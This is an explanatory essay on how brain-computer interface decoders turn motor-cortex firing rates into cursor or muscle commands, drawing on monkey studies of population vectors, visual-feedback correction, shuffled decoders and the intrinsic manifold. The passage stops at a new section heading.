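# Learning to control arbitrary brain-computer interface decoders, and what successful readout does not show

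## What a decoder does and what it assumes

A brain-computer interface (BCI), or brain-machine interface, records neural activity and uses it to control a device, such as a cursor on a screen, a robotic arm, a wheelchair, or a stimulator that makes a paralysed person's own muscles contract. Engineers build BCIs mainly to restore movement to people who have lost it through injury or disease, and neuroscientists use them in animals to study how brains learn. A BCI for movement needs electrodes to pick up the activity, a formula called the decoder to turn the activity into a command, a device to carry out the command, and some way for the user to see or hear the result.

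The people who design a decoder and choose the numbers in its formula usually assume that the recorded neurons carry a particular variable, often the direction and speed at which the subject wants to move. This variable is the decoder's *assumed content*. The formula is only arithmetic and does not include the assumption.

### From electrodes to firing rates

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. An electrode close to a neuron registers each spike as a small, sharp change in voltage. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena (2009) recorded from the primary motor cortex of two macaque monkeys, an area that helps to drive voluntary movement. They used arrays of 64 tungsten wires, each 35 micrometres thick. By comparing the shapes of the spikes, they could tell neurons apart and follow the same fifteen in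 one monkey and ten in the other from day to day.

Human brain-computer interfaces often don't sort spikes by neuron. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (2026), for example, filtered the voltage on each electrode and counted every crossing of a fixed threshold as a spike.

Dividing a spike count by time gives a firing rate. Ganguly and Carmena counted spikes in bins of 100 milliseconds, so three spikes in a bin make a rate of 30 per second. The 2026 system used bins of 20 milliseconds and then smoothed the counts, since a single short bin holds very few spikes. In both cases, the decoder receives a list of numbers many times a second, one for each neuron or electrode. The numbers are unlabeled, so the designer needs a theory or a data set that relates firing rates to movement. The classic theory is directional tuning.

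### Preferred directions and the population vector

Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982), in *On the Relations Between the Direction of Two-Dimensional Arm Movements*, trained monkeys to move a handle from a central light to one of eight lights arranged in a circle around it. Of 606 motor cortex neurons related to movements of the upper arm, 323 were active in this task, and 241 of those changed their firing in an orderly way with the direction of movement. Each fired most for one direction, its *preferred direction*, and gradually less for directions further away. For about three quarters of the 241, a cosine curve described the pattern:

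$$D = b_0 + c_1 \cos(\theta - \theta_0)$$

Here $D$ is the firing rate, $\theta$ the direction of movement, $\theta_0$ the preferred direction, $b_0$ the neuron's average rate and $c_1$ the depth of its tuning. A neuron with an average rate of 20 spikes per second and a tuning depth of 10 fires at 30 for movements in its preferred direction, at 20 for movements at right angles to it, and at 10 for movements in the opposite direction.

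Tuning this broad makes a single neuron a poor guide. A rate of 25 from the neuron just described fits a movement 60 degrees to the left of its preferred direction as well as one 60 degrees to the right. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, therefore combined many neurons. In their scheme each neuron "votes" for its own preferred direction, with a strength proportional to the change in its firing rate, and a neuron that falls below its reference rate votes the opposite way. The sum of the votes is the *population vector*:

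$$\mathbf{P} = \sum_i w_i \mathbf{C}_i$$

where $\mathbf{C}_i$ is an arrow of length one along the preferred direction of neuron $i$, and $w_i$ is the strength of its vote.

With 475 neurons from two monkeys reaching in three dimensions, the population vector missed the true direction of movement by 14.6 degrees on average. The researchers calculated this error using the firing rates that each neuron's tuning curve predicted. Across twelve ways of scaling each neuron's contribution, the average error ranged from 9.8 to 34.9 degrees. It was largest when they used raw changes in rate, presumably because a few fast-firing neurons then dominate the sum. Using the rates observed in successive 20-millisecond steps, they also found that the vector could point in the direction of the coming movement 160 milliseconds before the arm moved. That lead is a large part of the method's appeal for BCIs,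 because a signal that comes before the movement looks like a plan for it.

Georgopoulos and colleagues also showed that the population vector is exact if the tuning curves are symmetric around the preferred direction, the preferred directions are spread evenly through space, and the neurons' average rates and depths of tuning are unrelated to their preferred directions. In two dimensions, a cosine-tuned neuron with preferred direction $\mathbf{C}$ changes its rate by $c(\mathbf{C}\cdot\mathbf{M})$ for a movement in direction $\mathbf{M}$, so it contributes $c(\mathbf{C}\cdot\mathbf{M})\mathbf{C}$ to the sum. When the preferred directions are spread evenly around the circle, the components perpendicular to $\mathbf{M}$ cancel and the sum points along $\mathbf{M}$. When most of the preferred directions are left or right, these components generally don't cancel, and the sum tilts towards the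 horizontal even if every neuron is perfectly tuned.

Mahan and Georgopoulos (2013), in *Motor directional tuning across brain areas*, list parietal cortex, the basal ganglia and the cerebellum among the areas where researchers have found directional tuning. They also note that neurons are tuned to the direction of a push when the hand does not move, so "tuned to direction" could refer to the direction of a movement or of a push. Some neuroscientists doubt that tuning is the right way to describe motor cortex, as the title of *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016) makes clear.

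### The decoder as a weighted sum

The population vector belongs to a larger family, the linear decoders. A linear decoder multiplies each firing rate by a weight and adds up the results, once for each dimension of movement. For a cursor on a screen:

$$\mathbf{v} = W\mathbf{r}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of firing rates, each measured relative to its average, $\mathbf{v}$ is the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity, and $W$ is a table of weights with two rows and one column per neuron. Each column is the velocity added to the cursor by one extra spike per second from that neuron. In the population vector decoder, each column points in its neuron's preferred direction, with a length the designer chooses.

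Ganguly and Carmena used a somewhat more complex version. Their decoder estimated shoulder and elbow angles from each neuron's activity in ten successive 100-millisecond bins, and a further step converted the angles into a cursor position. With fifteen neurons, that makes 150 weights per joint. Other decoders also take recent movement into account. For example, the Kalman filter in the 2026 human system combines a prediction from the cursor's recent motion with information from the latest spikes.

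The decoder uses $W\mathbf{r}$ to turn fifteen firing rates into two cursor velocities. Many different firing patterns therefore move the cursor in exactly the same way, and someone who sees only the cursor cannot tell them apart.

### Where the weights come from

Designers usually *calibrate* a decoder rather than derive its weights from theory. They record neural activity together with movement, then choose the weights that predict the movement with the least error. Ganguly and Carmena used ten minutes of data from a monkey reaching with its arm in a robotic frame that measured the joint angles. They then tested the predictions on two minutes of reaching they had left out of the fit.

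A paralysed person has no arm movement to measure. Researchers can instead record brain activity while the person watches, imagines or attempts cued movements, as *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* (2019) explains. In the 2026 human system, the cursor first moved to the target by itself while the participant imagined moving to follow it, and the researchers fitted the decoder to the cursor's velocity. The participant then steered the cursor with this first decoder while the computer damped every command that pointed away from the straight line to the target. The researchers used this second round to refine the calibration.

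This step introduces the assumption about content. The researchers did not measure what the participant intended, but used the cursor's velocity as a substitute because they had asked the participant to follow along. The activity may instead have reflected the sight of the moving cursor, attention to the target, or the effort of the imagined muscles. All of these vary with the cursor's direction, so a regression might fit about as well. Neurons can be tuned to direction when a subject is only watching a movement, and the calibration in *Uniform and Non-uniform Perturbations in Brain-Machine Interface Task Elicit Similar Neural Strategies* (2016) depended on this.

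Recordings made during real arm movements narrow down which variables motor cortex firing might represent, but they can't single one out, because the direction of a reach is correlated with forces, joint angles and muscle activity. In 1982, Georgopoulos and colleagues already cited studies that related motor cortex firing to force, direction and velocity.

The individual weights are also unreliable evidence about individual neurons. When neurons' firing rates rise and fall together, one neuron can substitute for another in a regression, so the fit may assign a large weight to either. Ganguly and Carmena point out that two decoders can predict the same movements equally well with different weights, even when the data for both come from a single recording session. A large weight therefore shows that a neuron was useful in that fit, given the other neurons included. A successful calibration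 shows that rates and movements were correlated in the recorded data, but not that the neurons carry intended velocity or will continue to carry it once the subject starts using the device.

### Open loop and closed loop

Decoding is *open loop* when the subject neither sees the decoder's output nor feels any effect of it. For example, researchers computed the population vectors of 1988 from recordings of two monkeys that never saw them. Decoding is *closed loop*, as in everyday use of a BCI, when it runs in real time and the subject sees the output and so can correct it or learn from it.

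Decoders are judged differently in open loop and closed loop. In open loop, the test is prediction, usually measured by how closely the decoded movement matches a recorded movement. In closed loop, there may be no other movement to compare with, and the usual measures are how often and how fast the subject reaches the target. According to the 2019 paper on decoder design, the decoder that best predicts intended movement in the calibration data is not always the one that a person can use best.

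Closing the loop also gives the experimenter unusual control over the task. Orsborn and Carmena (2013) point out in *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces* that the experimenter decides which neural activity counts, how it maps onto the output, which variables the subject controls and what feedback the subject gets. With a natural arm, the path from a spike in motor cortex to the motion of the hand runs through the spinal cord and many muscles, and nobody can write it down in full. With a BCI, the experimenter knows exactly what each spike does to the cursor because they wrote the rule, but the rule does not explain what the spike was doing in the brain beforehand.

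### Biomimetic, arbitrary and perturbed decoders

A decoder is *biomimetic* when its weights come from the relation between neural activity and natural or imagined movement. *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* (2017) describes the aim as copying that relation as closely as possible so that the user has little to learn.

An *arbitrary* decoder has weights that don't reflect a natural relation between neural activity and movement. Ganguly and Carmena made one by fitting a decoder for 41 neurons to arm movements, then randomly shuffling the sets of ten weights among the neurons, so that most neurons received a set fitted to another. The shuffled decoder could no longer reliably predict limb position, but the monkey still learned to control the cursor with it.

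A *perturbed* decoder is a working decoder that the experimenter has deliberately altered, for instance by rotating the direction in which some of the neurons push, to see whether the subject can adapt. The distinction between arbitrary and perturbed decoders is not sharp, since a shuffle is also an alteration. What the subject has already learned matters, so Orsborn and Carmena use "skill learning" for gaining control from scratch and "adaptation" for compensating for a change to a system that the subject already controls well.

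All of these decoders can have the same form, $\mathbf{v} = W\mathbf{r}$. A biomimetic decoder differs from an arbitrary one in how its weights were obtained, so no one could tell which kind it is from the weights alone.

### A decoder with two neurons

Imagine a BCI that records two neurons, each with an average rate of 20 spikes per second and a tuning depth of 10. Neuron A has its preferred direction to the right and neuron B has its preferred direction upwards. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for their changes from average. Calibration would give, up to an overall choice of speed:

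$$\begin{pmatrix} v_x \\ v_y \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} r_A \\ r_B \end{pmatrix}$$

Neuron A pushes the cursor right and neuron B pushes it up. Now swap the two columns, so that A pushes up and B pushes right:

$$\begin{pmatrix} v_x \\ v_y \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} r_A \\ r_B \end{pmatrix}$$

The neurons have not changed, and at first the subject goes on producing the same activity for the same intention.

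| Intended movement | Rates of A and B | $r_A$, $r_B$ | Cursor with fitted weights | Cursor with swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 30, 20 | 10, 0 | Right | Up |
| Up | 20, 30 | 0, 10 | Up | Right |
| Up and right | 27.1, 27.1 | 7.1, 7.1 | Up and right | Up and right |
| Up and left | 12.9, 27.1 | −7.1, 7.1 | Up and left | Down and right |

When the target is at the upper left, the cursor starts moving in exactly the opposite direction, but an experimenter who tested only the upper-right target would notice nothing wrong.

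Suppose that the subject practises with the swapped weights until the cursor goes wherever it should. Whenever the cursor moves straight to the right, B's firing must now rise while A's stays at its average. Taken at face value, the swapped weights mean that B carries rightward velocity. B may have come to do that, or it may still fire for upward movement, as it always did, and the subject may have learned to aim up to move the cursor right. The cursor's path would be the same in both cases, so good control does not by itself confirm what the decoder's designer assumed about the neurons.

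## How visual feedback hides a decoder's errors

The subject in the two-neuron example had to practise before the cursor went where it should. With many other wrong decoders, a user who can see the cursor will hit the target on the first attempt. Similarly, the driver of a car that pulls to the left can keep it in its lane by nudging the wheel whenever it drifts, and after an hour may also hold the wheel slightly to the right without thinking about it.

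A BCI user can compensate for a decoder's errors through *online correction*, *learning*, or both. In online correction, the user watches the cursor and changes the command during the movement. In learning, a change lasts from one movement to the next, so the command is different from the start, before the user has seen the cursor go wrong. Either way the cursor ends up on the target, so an experimenter can't tell from the success rate alone which happened.

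### Steering with a rotated decoder

How much can online correction do by itself? Let $\mathbf{e}$ be the arrow from the cursor to the target, that is, the remaining error. Suppose the user always commands a velocity straight towards the target and proportional to the distance left, $k\mathbf{e}$, where the gain $k$ sets how fast the user tries to close the distance. The decoder is wrong and turns every command by an angle $\theta$. Write $R_\theta$ for that rotation. The target stands still, so the error changes only because the cursor moves:

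$$\frac{d\mathbf{e}}{dt} = -k R_\theta \mathbf{e}$$

The squared distance to the target, $|\mathbf{e}|^2 = \mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{e}$, then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d|\mathbf{e}|^2}{dt} = 2\,\mathbf{e}\cdot\frac{d\mathbf{e}}{dt} = -2k\,\mathbf{e}\cdot(R_\theta\mathbf{e}) = -2k\cos\theta\,|\mathbf{e}|^2$$

The last step holds because $R_\theta\mathbf{e}$ has the same length as $\mathbf{e}$ and makes an angle $\theta$ with it. If $\theta$ is under 90 degrees, $\cos\theta$ is positive and the cursor's distance from the target keeps shrinking. The cursor starts in the wrong direction, but the user keeps re-aiming from its new position, so it spirals in to the target. At exactly 90 degrees it circles the target forever, and at larger angles it spirals away.

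The cursor moves at speed $k|\mathbf{e}|$ but approaches the target at only $\cos\theta$ times that speed, so it travels $1/\cos\theta$ millimetres for each millimetre it gets closer.

| Rotation | Speed of approach, compared with a correct decoder | Path length, compared with a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 1 |
| 30° | 87% | 1.15 |
| 60° | 50% | 2 |
| 80° | 17% | 5.8 |
| 90° | 0% | Never arrives |

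With a 60-degree rotation, the cursor approaches the target half as fast and travels twice as far, but it still gets there, even though the user has learned nothing and at each moment issues the command that would be right for a correct decoder. Whether the success rate reveals the problem depends on the time limit. If a movement normally takes one second, a limit of 1.75 seconds would make movements fail at 60 degrees, while those at 30 degrees would still succeed.

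Online correction doesn't work with every decoder. With the swapped weights of the two-neuron example, a command towards the upper left moves the cursor to the lower right, so each attempt to correct an error along that diagonal makes it bigger. The derivation also assumes that the user can readily produce whatever firing a correction needs, but monkeys could not do so with some of the altered decoders that Sadtler and colleagues gave them in 2014.

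### Delay and noise

Real users see the cursor late. In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) measured how long a new target took to affect the recorded activity in motor cortex. The delay was 100 milliseconds in one monkey and 133 in the other. Smoothing the firing rates also makes the cursor lag behind the activity, often by about another 100 milliseconds.

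If the user responds to the error as it was $\tau$ seconds ago, the cursor settles on the target only when

$$|\theta| + k\tau < \frac{\pi}{2}$$

with the angles in radians. At the limit, the cursor circles the target at $k$ radians per second. By the time the user's response takes effect, the direction to the target has turned by $k\tau$, and this adds to the decoder's own rotation. With a total delay of 0.2 seconds and a gain of 2 per second, the delay uses up 23 degrees and leaves a margin of 67. At a gain of 3 per second the margin is 56 degrees, and the cursor with the 60-degree rotation now spirals outwards. The user could get it back under control by slowing down.

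In a talk on BCI design, Srinivasan (2012) listed a related finding by Cunningham and Shenoy that closed-loop error grows as the time bins get wider. Wider bins average out more noise, but they make the user wait longer to see the result of a command.

Monkeys seem to compensate for part of the delay by predicting where the cursor is. Golub and colleagues found that the monkeys' commands pointed closest to the target when drawn from the cursor's current position, which the monkeys could not yet have seen, rather than from the last position they had seen. This should recover some of the margin, though a user with the wrong idea of the decoder will also predict the wrong position.

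Noise in the firing rates keeps the cursor from settling completely. If it adds random jitter to the velocity, the average squared distance from the target levels off at a value proportional to $1/(k\cos\theta)$, which at 60 degrees is twice the value for a correct decoder. A higher gain reduces this distance but leaves less margin for delay. These trade-offs are predictable. *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* modeled each of three human users as a feedback controller, and the models predicted how performance would change with the decoder's speed and smoothing in data not used to fit them.

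### Decoders compared on recordings and in use

Since users correct errors, a decoder that does badly on recorded data may work well in practice. The population vector is a good test case because its output tilts when preferred directions are unevenly spread. For two neurons with preferred directions at 0 and 45 degrees, an attempt to move straight up sends the cursor up and to the right, 45 degrees off. The *optimal linear estimator* removes the tilt by having each neuron push the cursor in a direction other than its preferred one, chosen so that the pushes sum to the intended movement.

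Chase, Schwartz and Kass (2009), in *Bias, optimal linear estimation, and the differences between open-loop simulation…*, had one monkey alternate between two decoders, the population vector and the linear estimator, using the same 30 recorded units for both. In simulations where the subject simply aimed at each target, the population vector missed consistently and the linear estimator did not. In actual use, the monkey succeeded on every trial, and its paths were fairly straight with either decoder. When the researchers ran the activity from one decoder's trials through the other decoder, the paths skewed towards a diagonal. This showed that the decoders produced different movements from the same activity and that the monkey had been compensating for the difference.

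Chase and colleagues attributed this to re-aiming. They suspected that the monkey aimed straight at the targets with the linear estimator, but with the population vector had learned how the decoder changes a command's direction and aimed to one side of the target to compensate. They simulated closed-loop control with this re-aiming and without online correction, and reproduced the result. But online correction alone might have been enough, because the population vector is always less than 90 degrees off (unless all the preferred directions lie on one line). For a command in direction $\mathbf{M}$, a neuron with preferred direction $\mathbf{C}$ adds a push whose component along $\mathbf{M}$ is $c(\mathbf{C}\cdot\mathbf{M})^2$, which is never negative.

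The skewed paths don't show whether the monkey re-aimed from the start or corrected along the way, either. In both cases, because a linear decoder adds up the commands, commands that take the cursor to the target through one decoder must take it somewhere else through a decoder with a different tilt. Straight paths are better evidence of re-aiming, but for more than 20 neurons with randomly spread preferred directions, the average tilt is under 10 degrees, and at 10 degrees a path made by online correction alone is only 1.5% longer than a straight line.

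In *Comparison of brain–computer interface decoding algorithms in open-loop and closed-loop control*, Koyama, Chase and colleagues (2009) compared nine decoders on recordings of a monkey's hand movements and three of them in closed-loop control. One of those three, a state-space decoder, smooths the path by assuming that velocity changes little from one moment to the next, while the other two average the last five bins of spikes. The errors below are mean squared errors in velocity, in units of 0.01 (m/s)².

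| Decoder | Error on recordings, 66 neurons | Error on recordings, 30 neurons | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population vector | 2.33 | 3.78 | About the same path length and variability as the linear estimator |
| Optimal linear estimator | 1.46 | 2.22 | Slightly slower to the target than the population vector |
| State-space decoder | 1.01 | 1.32 | Paths about 90% as long as with the other two, and less variable |

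When the decoders were tested on recorded data, the population vector's error was 60% larger than the linear estimator's. That gap disappeared when the monkey used the decoders, while the state-space decoder kept its advantage. Koyama and colleagues concluded that subjects compensate for a decoder's bias but are much less likely to compensate for its variance. The delay before a user can respond to visual feedback makes this result expected, because a bias stays the same long enough for the user to see it and act on it, while random jitter has already changed by then. The researchers also point out that they never rewarded the monkey for smoother movements, so it may not have tried to make them.

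In the 2009 experiment, Chase and colleagues also tried a version of the linear estimator that accounts for correlated noise between neurons and is, in theory, the best of all. It has many more numbers to estimate, which increases variance, and in simulation it needed more than 20 minutes of calibration data to match the simpler decoders. After several attempts to use it, the monkey refused to work.

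Even when control is highly successful, there can be a large mismatch between how a decoder works and how the subject "believes" it works. Golub and colleagues estimated each monkey's belief from its neural activity, assuming it was always trying to move the cursor straight to the target. The monkeys hit nearly every target, usually in under a second, yet the estimated mismatch accounted for about 65% of the remaining errors in the cursor's direction.

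Andrew Schwartz, whose laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh worked on both decoder comparisons, had described such compensation in 2005, when he presented a monkey that fed itself with a robotic arm. "Our algorithm is not exactly what is going on in the brain," he said, according to Live Science's *Monkey's Brain Runs Robotic Arm*. The reporter adds that the monkey's brain adapts its signal to be closer to the algorithm. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta quotes this passage in *Extending, Changing, and Explaining the Brain* (2013) and cites Koyama and colleagues for the point that the algorithm introduces biases that the brain must compensate for.

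The biases are real, but they don't show that the brain's signal moved towards the algorithm in any lasting way, because a user can overcome biases of this size by steering. The monkey with the robotic arm did get faster with practice, which suggests that it learned something.

### Detecting what the user has learned

An experimenter can test whether a user has learned by examining the part of a movement that comes before visual feedback can act. The surest way to exclude feedback is to hide the cursor. Chase, Kass and Schwartz (*Behavioral and neural correlates of visuomotor adaptation observed through a brain-computer interface*, 2012) calibrated a population vector decoder for each of two monkeys, then rotated the directions in which a random subset of the neurons pushed the cursor. Rotating half of them by 60 degrees, for example, turns the cursor's movement by 30 degrees and slows it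 to 87% of its original speed.

In 88 of the 124 experiments, the cursor stayed invisible until it was 45 millimetres from the centre, with the targets at 85 millimetres. The researchers measured its direction at 42.5 millimetres, before the monkey could see it on that trial, so any improvement at that point had to come from earlier trials. The monkeys did improve over a typical session of about 240 successful movements, about as fast as people adapt their arm movements to a rotated view. They adapted much less to the loss of speed.

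The other sign of learning is an *aftereffect*, an error that appears when the experimenter restores the old decoder. Suppose a decoder turns every command 30 degrees clockwise. A user who only corrects online keeps aiming at the target, so when the rotation stops, the cursor immediately goes straight. A user who has learned to aim 30 degrees anticlockwise keeps doing so for a while, so the cursor misses on the anticlockwise side.

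Ferrea, Morel and Gail (2025), in *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands…*, found this pattern in two monkeys moving a cursor in three-dimensional virtual reality. After 160 normal trials, the researchers rotated the cursor's movement by 30 degrees for 300 trials. The error, measured halfway to the target, began at about 21 degrees in both monkeys and gradually declined. When they removed the rotation, the cursor missed in the opposite direction, by about 12 degrees in one monkey and 17 in the other, though the second figure comes from only four sessions. Online correction can't explain these misses, because there was no longer a rotation to correct.

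The error may have started at 21 degrees rather than 30 because of online correction, which Ferrea and colleagues tried to limit by measuring at the halfway point. In the idealised derivation above, a cursor with a 30-degree rotation is only 20 to 21 degrees off the straight line by halfway, even without learning. The close match may be a coincidence, since real monkeys see the cursor after a delay and may learn a little within the first few trials. Still, the derivation shows how early in a movement the error has to be measured. For the same reason, the first few uses of a decoder test its assumed content better than the hundredth does.

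The absence of an aftereffect is weaker evidence, because a user who has learned two decoders may be able to switch between them. The monkey in the 2009 comparison had long practice with the population vector and adjusted quickly each time the decoder changed.

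## Arbitrary decoders that monkeys learned, and those they did not

The altered decoders described so far stayed fairly close to a fitted one, so a monkey could cope with them by steering or by aiming to one side of the target. Other experimenters have used decoders with no link to natural movement, the simplest of which uses a single neuron.

### One neuron at a time

In *Operant Conditioning of Cortical Unit Activity* (1969), Eberhard Fetz rewarded monkeys for changing the firing of single neurons in the cortex. In operant conditioning, an animal learns to do whatever earns a reward. The monkeys quickly learned to control neurons that Fetz had only just found, so he did not need to know what a neuron normally did before using it.

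Moritz, Perlmutter and Fetz (2008), in *Direct control of paralyzed muscles by cortical neurons*, used the same approach to let two monkeys move a paralysed wrist. They took every neuron they could isolate well in the hand and wrist area of motor cortex, whether or not it seemed to have anything to do with movement. The monkey began by pushing with its wrist to steer a cursor to eight targets, which let the researchers measure whether the neuron's firing depended on the direction of the push. Then the neuron's firing rate moved the cursor instead, and for ten minutes the monkey earned applesauce by holding the rate high or low, as the targets required. Next the researchers numbed the nerves to the wrist muscles with a local anaesthetic. Finally, they used the neuron's rate to set an electric current that made the paralysed muscles contract:

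$$I = g\,(r - r_0)$$

Here $r$ is the firing rate averaged over half a second, $r_0$ the threshold below which no current flows, and $g$ the gain. In one session the threshold was 16 spikes per second and the gain was 0.4 milliamps for each spike per second above that threshold. A rate of 26 therefore gave 4 milliamps, and a rate of 41 reached the safety limit of 10. The cursor now showed the force at the wrist, so the monkey had to fire the neuron to contract the muscle and quieten it to relax the muscle.

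This worked with 44 of the 45 neurons the researchers tried. The monkeys hit about 4 targets per minute in their first two minutes with a neuron and about 14 per minute in their best two. They contracted the muscle at the wrong time for 21% of targets at first and under 1% at their best. Practice with each neuron lasted 66 minutes on average. Every ten minutes, the researchers switched off the stimulator to check that the wrist was still paralysed. Without it, the monkeys could produce only about a fifth of the force they needed.

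The monkey also learned other ways of connecting neurons to muscles. With eleven neurons, the current rose as the firing rate fell, and the monkey did just as well. With seven, high firing rates in a single neuron drove the muscles that bend the wrist, and low rates drove those that extend it. The monkey learned to use five pairs of neurons as well, with each neuron in a pair driving a different muscle group.

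Moritz and colleagues measured the tuning of 38 neurons. Nine were tuned to the direction of wrist force and 29 were not, but they found no difference between the two groups in how well the monkeys controlled the muscles. The strength of tuning accounted for 33% of the variation in performance during the first ten minutes of moving the cursor, but only 3% of the variation in peak performance with the muscles. Tuning seems to have helped the monkeys at first, but to have stopped mattering once they had practiced.

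Nine tuned neurons are too few to rule out a modest advantage, and 39 of the 44 successful neurons came from one monkey. A neuron with no tuning to wrist force may also be related to the fingers or the elbow. But the main limitation is that a single neuron is easy to control. The monkey can raise the neuron's firing rate in any way it likes, regardless of what the rest of the motor cortex does.

### A shuffled decoder with 41 neurons

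When a decoder uses many neurons to move the cursor, the monkey has to produce the right combination of firing rates. In most earlier studies of such decoders, the researchers refitted the decoder each day and recorded from a changing set of neurons, so the monkeys probably had to learn a new rule each time. Ganguly and Carmena kept both the decoder and the neurons fixed. One monkey used the same 15 neurons for 19 days, and the other used a group of ten.

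The monkeys had to hold the cursor at the centre for about a quarter of a second and then move it to one of eight targets within ten seconds. The researchers restrained the arm each monkey had used for the task, and neither monkey moved its arms while controlling the cursor. Spontaneous activity completed a trial only about once in ten minutes, so very little of the monkeys' success was due to luck.

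Both monkeys improved from day to day, and their cursor paths, which meandered at first, became more direct and more alike. The monkey with 15 neurons stopped improving after the eighth day, when it could control the cursor accurately from the first minutes of a session. From then on, 14 of its 15 neurons kept the same preferred direction during cursor control. Ganguly and Carmena call this stable relation between neurons and cursor a "prosthetic motor map". The same map appeared in the first 200 milliseconds of each movement, probably too early for online correction to explain it.

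The monkeys seemed to use the whole group of neurons. When the researchers removed three neurons at random from a well-practised decoder, accuracy fell by more than half, and the movements that still succeeded took 5.3 seconds instead of 2.5.

The shuffled decoder for 41 neurons was the hardest test. The more experienced monkey, from the 19-day experiment, reached the target on 94% of trials from the third day to the eighth, with a standard deviation of 1%. It took 2.5 seconds on average, about as long as with a fitted decoder. A stable map formed again. Over the same eight days, the neurons' preferred directions during real arm movements did not change significantly, so the monkey had learned to use these neurons for the decoder without disrupting their use in arm movement. This was one shuffle in one monkey, but it is enough to show that a learnable decoder need not resemble the natural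 relation between firing and movement.

The monkeys' learning was specific to the decoder's weights. Ganguly and Carmena fitted a new decoder to fresh arm movements, which it predicted about as well as the old one did, but it gave some neurons different weights. When the researchers swapped it in without warning, for blocks of about 20 minutes, performance dropped in both monkeys, then recovered quickly when the old decoder returned. If the monkeys had only been producing their usual arm-movement signals, two decoders that predicted arm movements equally well should have worked about equally well. When the researchers refitted the decoder every day, performance varied and no stable map formed.

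With practice, one monkey learned to use two decoders with the same 15 neurons. The colour of the targets indicated which decoder was active. On the fourth day, the monkey succeeded on 97.5% of trials with one decoder and 99% with the other. Nine of the 15 neurons had different directional tuning under the two decoders. The tuning map for the older decoder stayed similar to its earlier versions, with an average correlation of 0.86, while the map for the newer decoder had a correlation of only 0.3 with those versions.

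### The intrinsic manifold

Results like these raised the possibility that monkeys could learn almost any decoder. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) tested this by giving two monkeys decoders that differed only in whether the monkeys could operate them with combinations of firing rates that their neurons already produced.

The recordings covered 85 to 91 units per day in primary motor cortex, where a unit is all the spikes detected on one electrode. A list of 90 firing rates can be treated as a point in a space with 90 dimensions. Neurons share inputs and are connected to each other, so many of their firing rates rise and fall together. As a result, the points stay close to a flat surface with far fewer dimensions, called the *intrinsic manifold*, rather than spreading out in every direction as they would if the units fired independently.

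Sadtler and colleagues estimated it with a method called factor analysis, which describes the firing rates as

$$\mathbf{u} = \Lambda\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is the list of rates, each standardised to have an average of zero, and $\mathbf{z}$ is a list of ten numbers called factors. Each column of the table $\Lambda$ is a pattern of units that change together when one factor changes, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is noise that is separate for each unit. The intrinsic manifold consists of every pattern that the ten factors can produce, that is, every combination of the columns of $\Lambda$.

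Ten patterns was a conventional choice rather than a discovery about motor cortex. The best estimate of the number averaged 9.8, but it ranged from 4 to 16 from day to day and grew with the amount of data. The estimate also used only about a minute of activity, recorded while the monkeys did a simple calibration task. A richer task might have revealed more patterns.

### Two ways to shuffle a decoder

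The decoder in this experiment worked in two steps. It first estimated the ten factors from the firing rates, then calculated the cursor's velocity from the factors. Leaving out a term that smooths the movement, and the rescaling of the factors, this is

$$\mathbf{v} = K\beta\mathbf{u}$$

where $\beta$ turns about 90 rates into ten factors and $K$ turns ten factors into two velocities. Sadtler and colleagues perturbed the decoder by inserting a shuffle, $S$, in one of two places:

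$$\mathbf{v} = K S \beta\mathbf{u} \quad \text{(within-manifold)} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{v} = K \beta S \mathbf{u} \quad \text{(outside-manifold)}$$

A within-manifold perturbation shuffles the ten factors. The decoder still responds to the familiar patterns, but each pattern now moves the cursor differently. An outside-manifold perturbation shuffles the units before the decoder estimates the factors, so the decoder responds to combinations of units that don't normally fire together.

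A made-up example with four neurons shows the difference. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 share an input and their firing rates always rise and fall together, and the same is true of neurons 3 and 4. The fitted decoder moves the cursor right by the average change of neurons 1 and 2 and up by the average change of neurons 3 and 4. The within-manifold perturbation swaps the two pairs. The outside-manifold perturbation swaps only neurons 2 and 3, so neurons 1 and 3 move the cursor right and neurons 2 and 4 move it up. The table gives the smallest changes in the four firing rates that produce each movement.

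| Movement | Fitted decoder | Within-manifold perturbation | Outside-manifold perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 10, 0, 10, 0 |
| Up | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 0, 10 |
| Up and right | 7.1, 7.1, 7.1, 7.1 | 7.1, 7.1, 7.1, 7.1 | 7.1, 7.1, 7.1, 7.1 |

The within-manifold perturbation only requires the monkey to use its existing activity patterns for different targets. Under the outside-manifold perturbation, the cursor stays on the diagonal as long as the neurons in each pair fire together, because the rightward and upward commands are then always equal. To move the cursor straight right, the monkey has to raise neuron 1's firing rate without raising neuron 2's.

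The real perturbations were less extreme than this. The cursor needs only two dimensions and the manifold has ten, so familiar patterns can nearly always move the cursor a little, even through a badly shuffled decoder. As a rough guide, if a set of weights points in a random direction in a 90-dimensional space, on average a ninth of its squared length lies within a ten-dimensional manifold. Familiar patterns would then move the cursor about a third as strongly as they would through weights that lie entirely within the manifold. So a monkey can get some control over such a decoder with its old patterns, but would need new ones for good control.

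### What the monkeys could learn in one session

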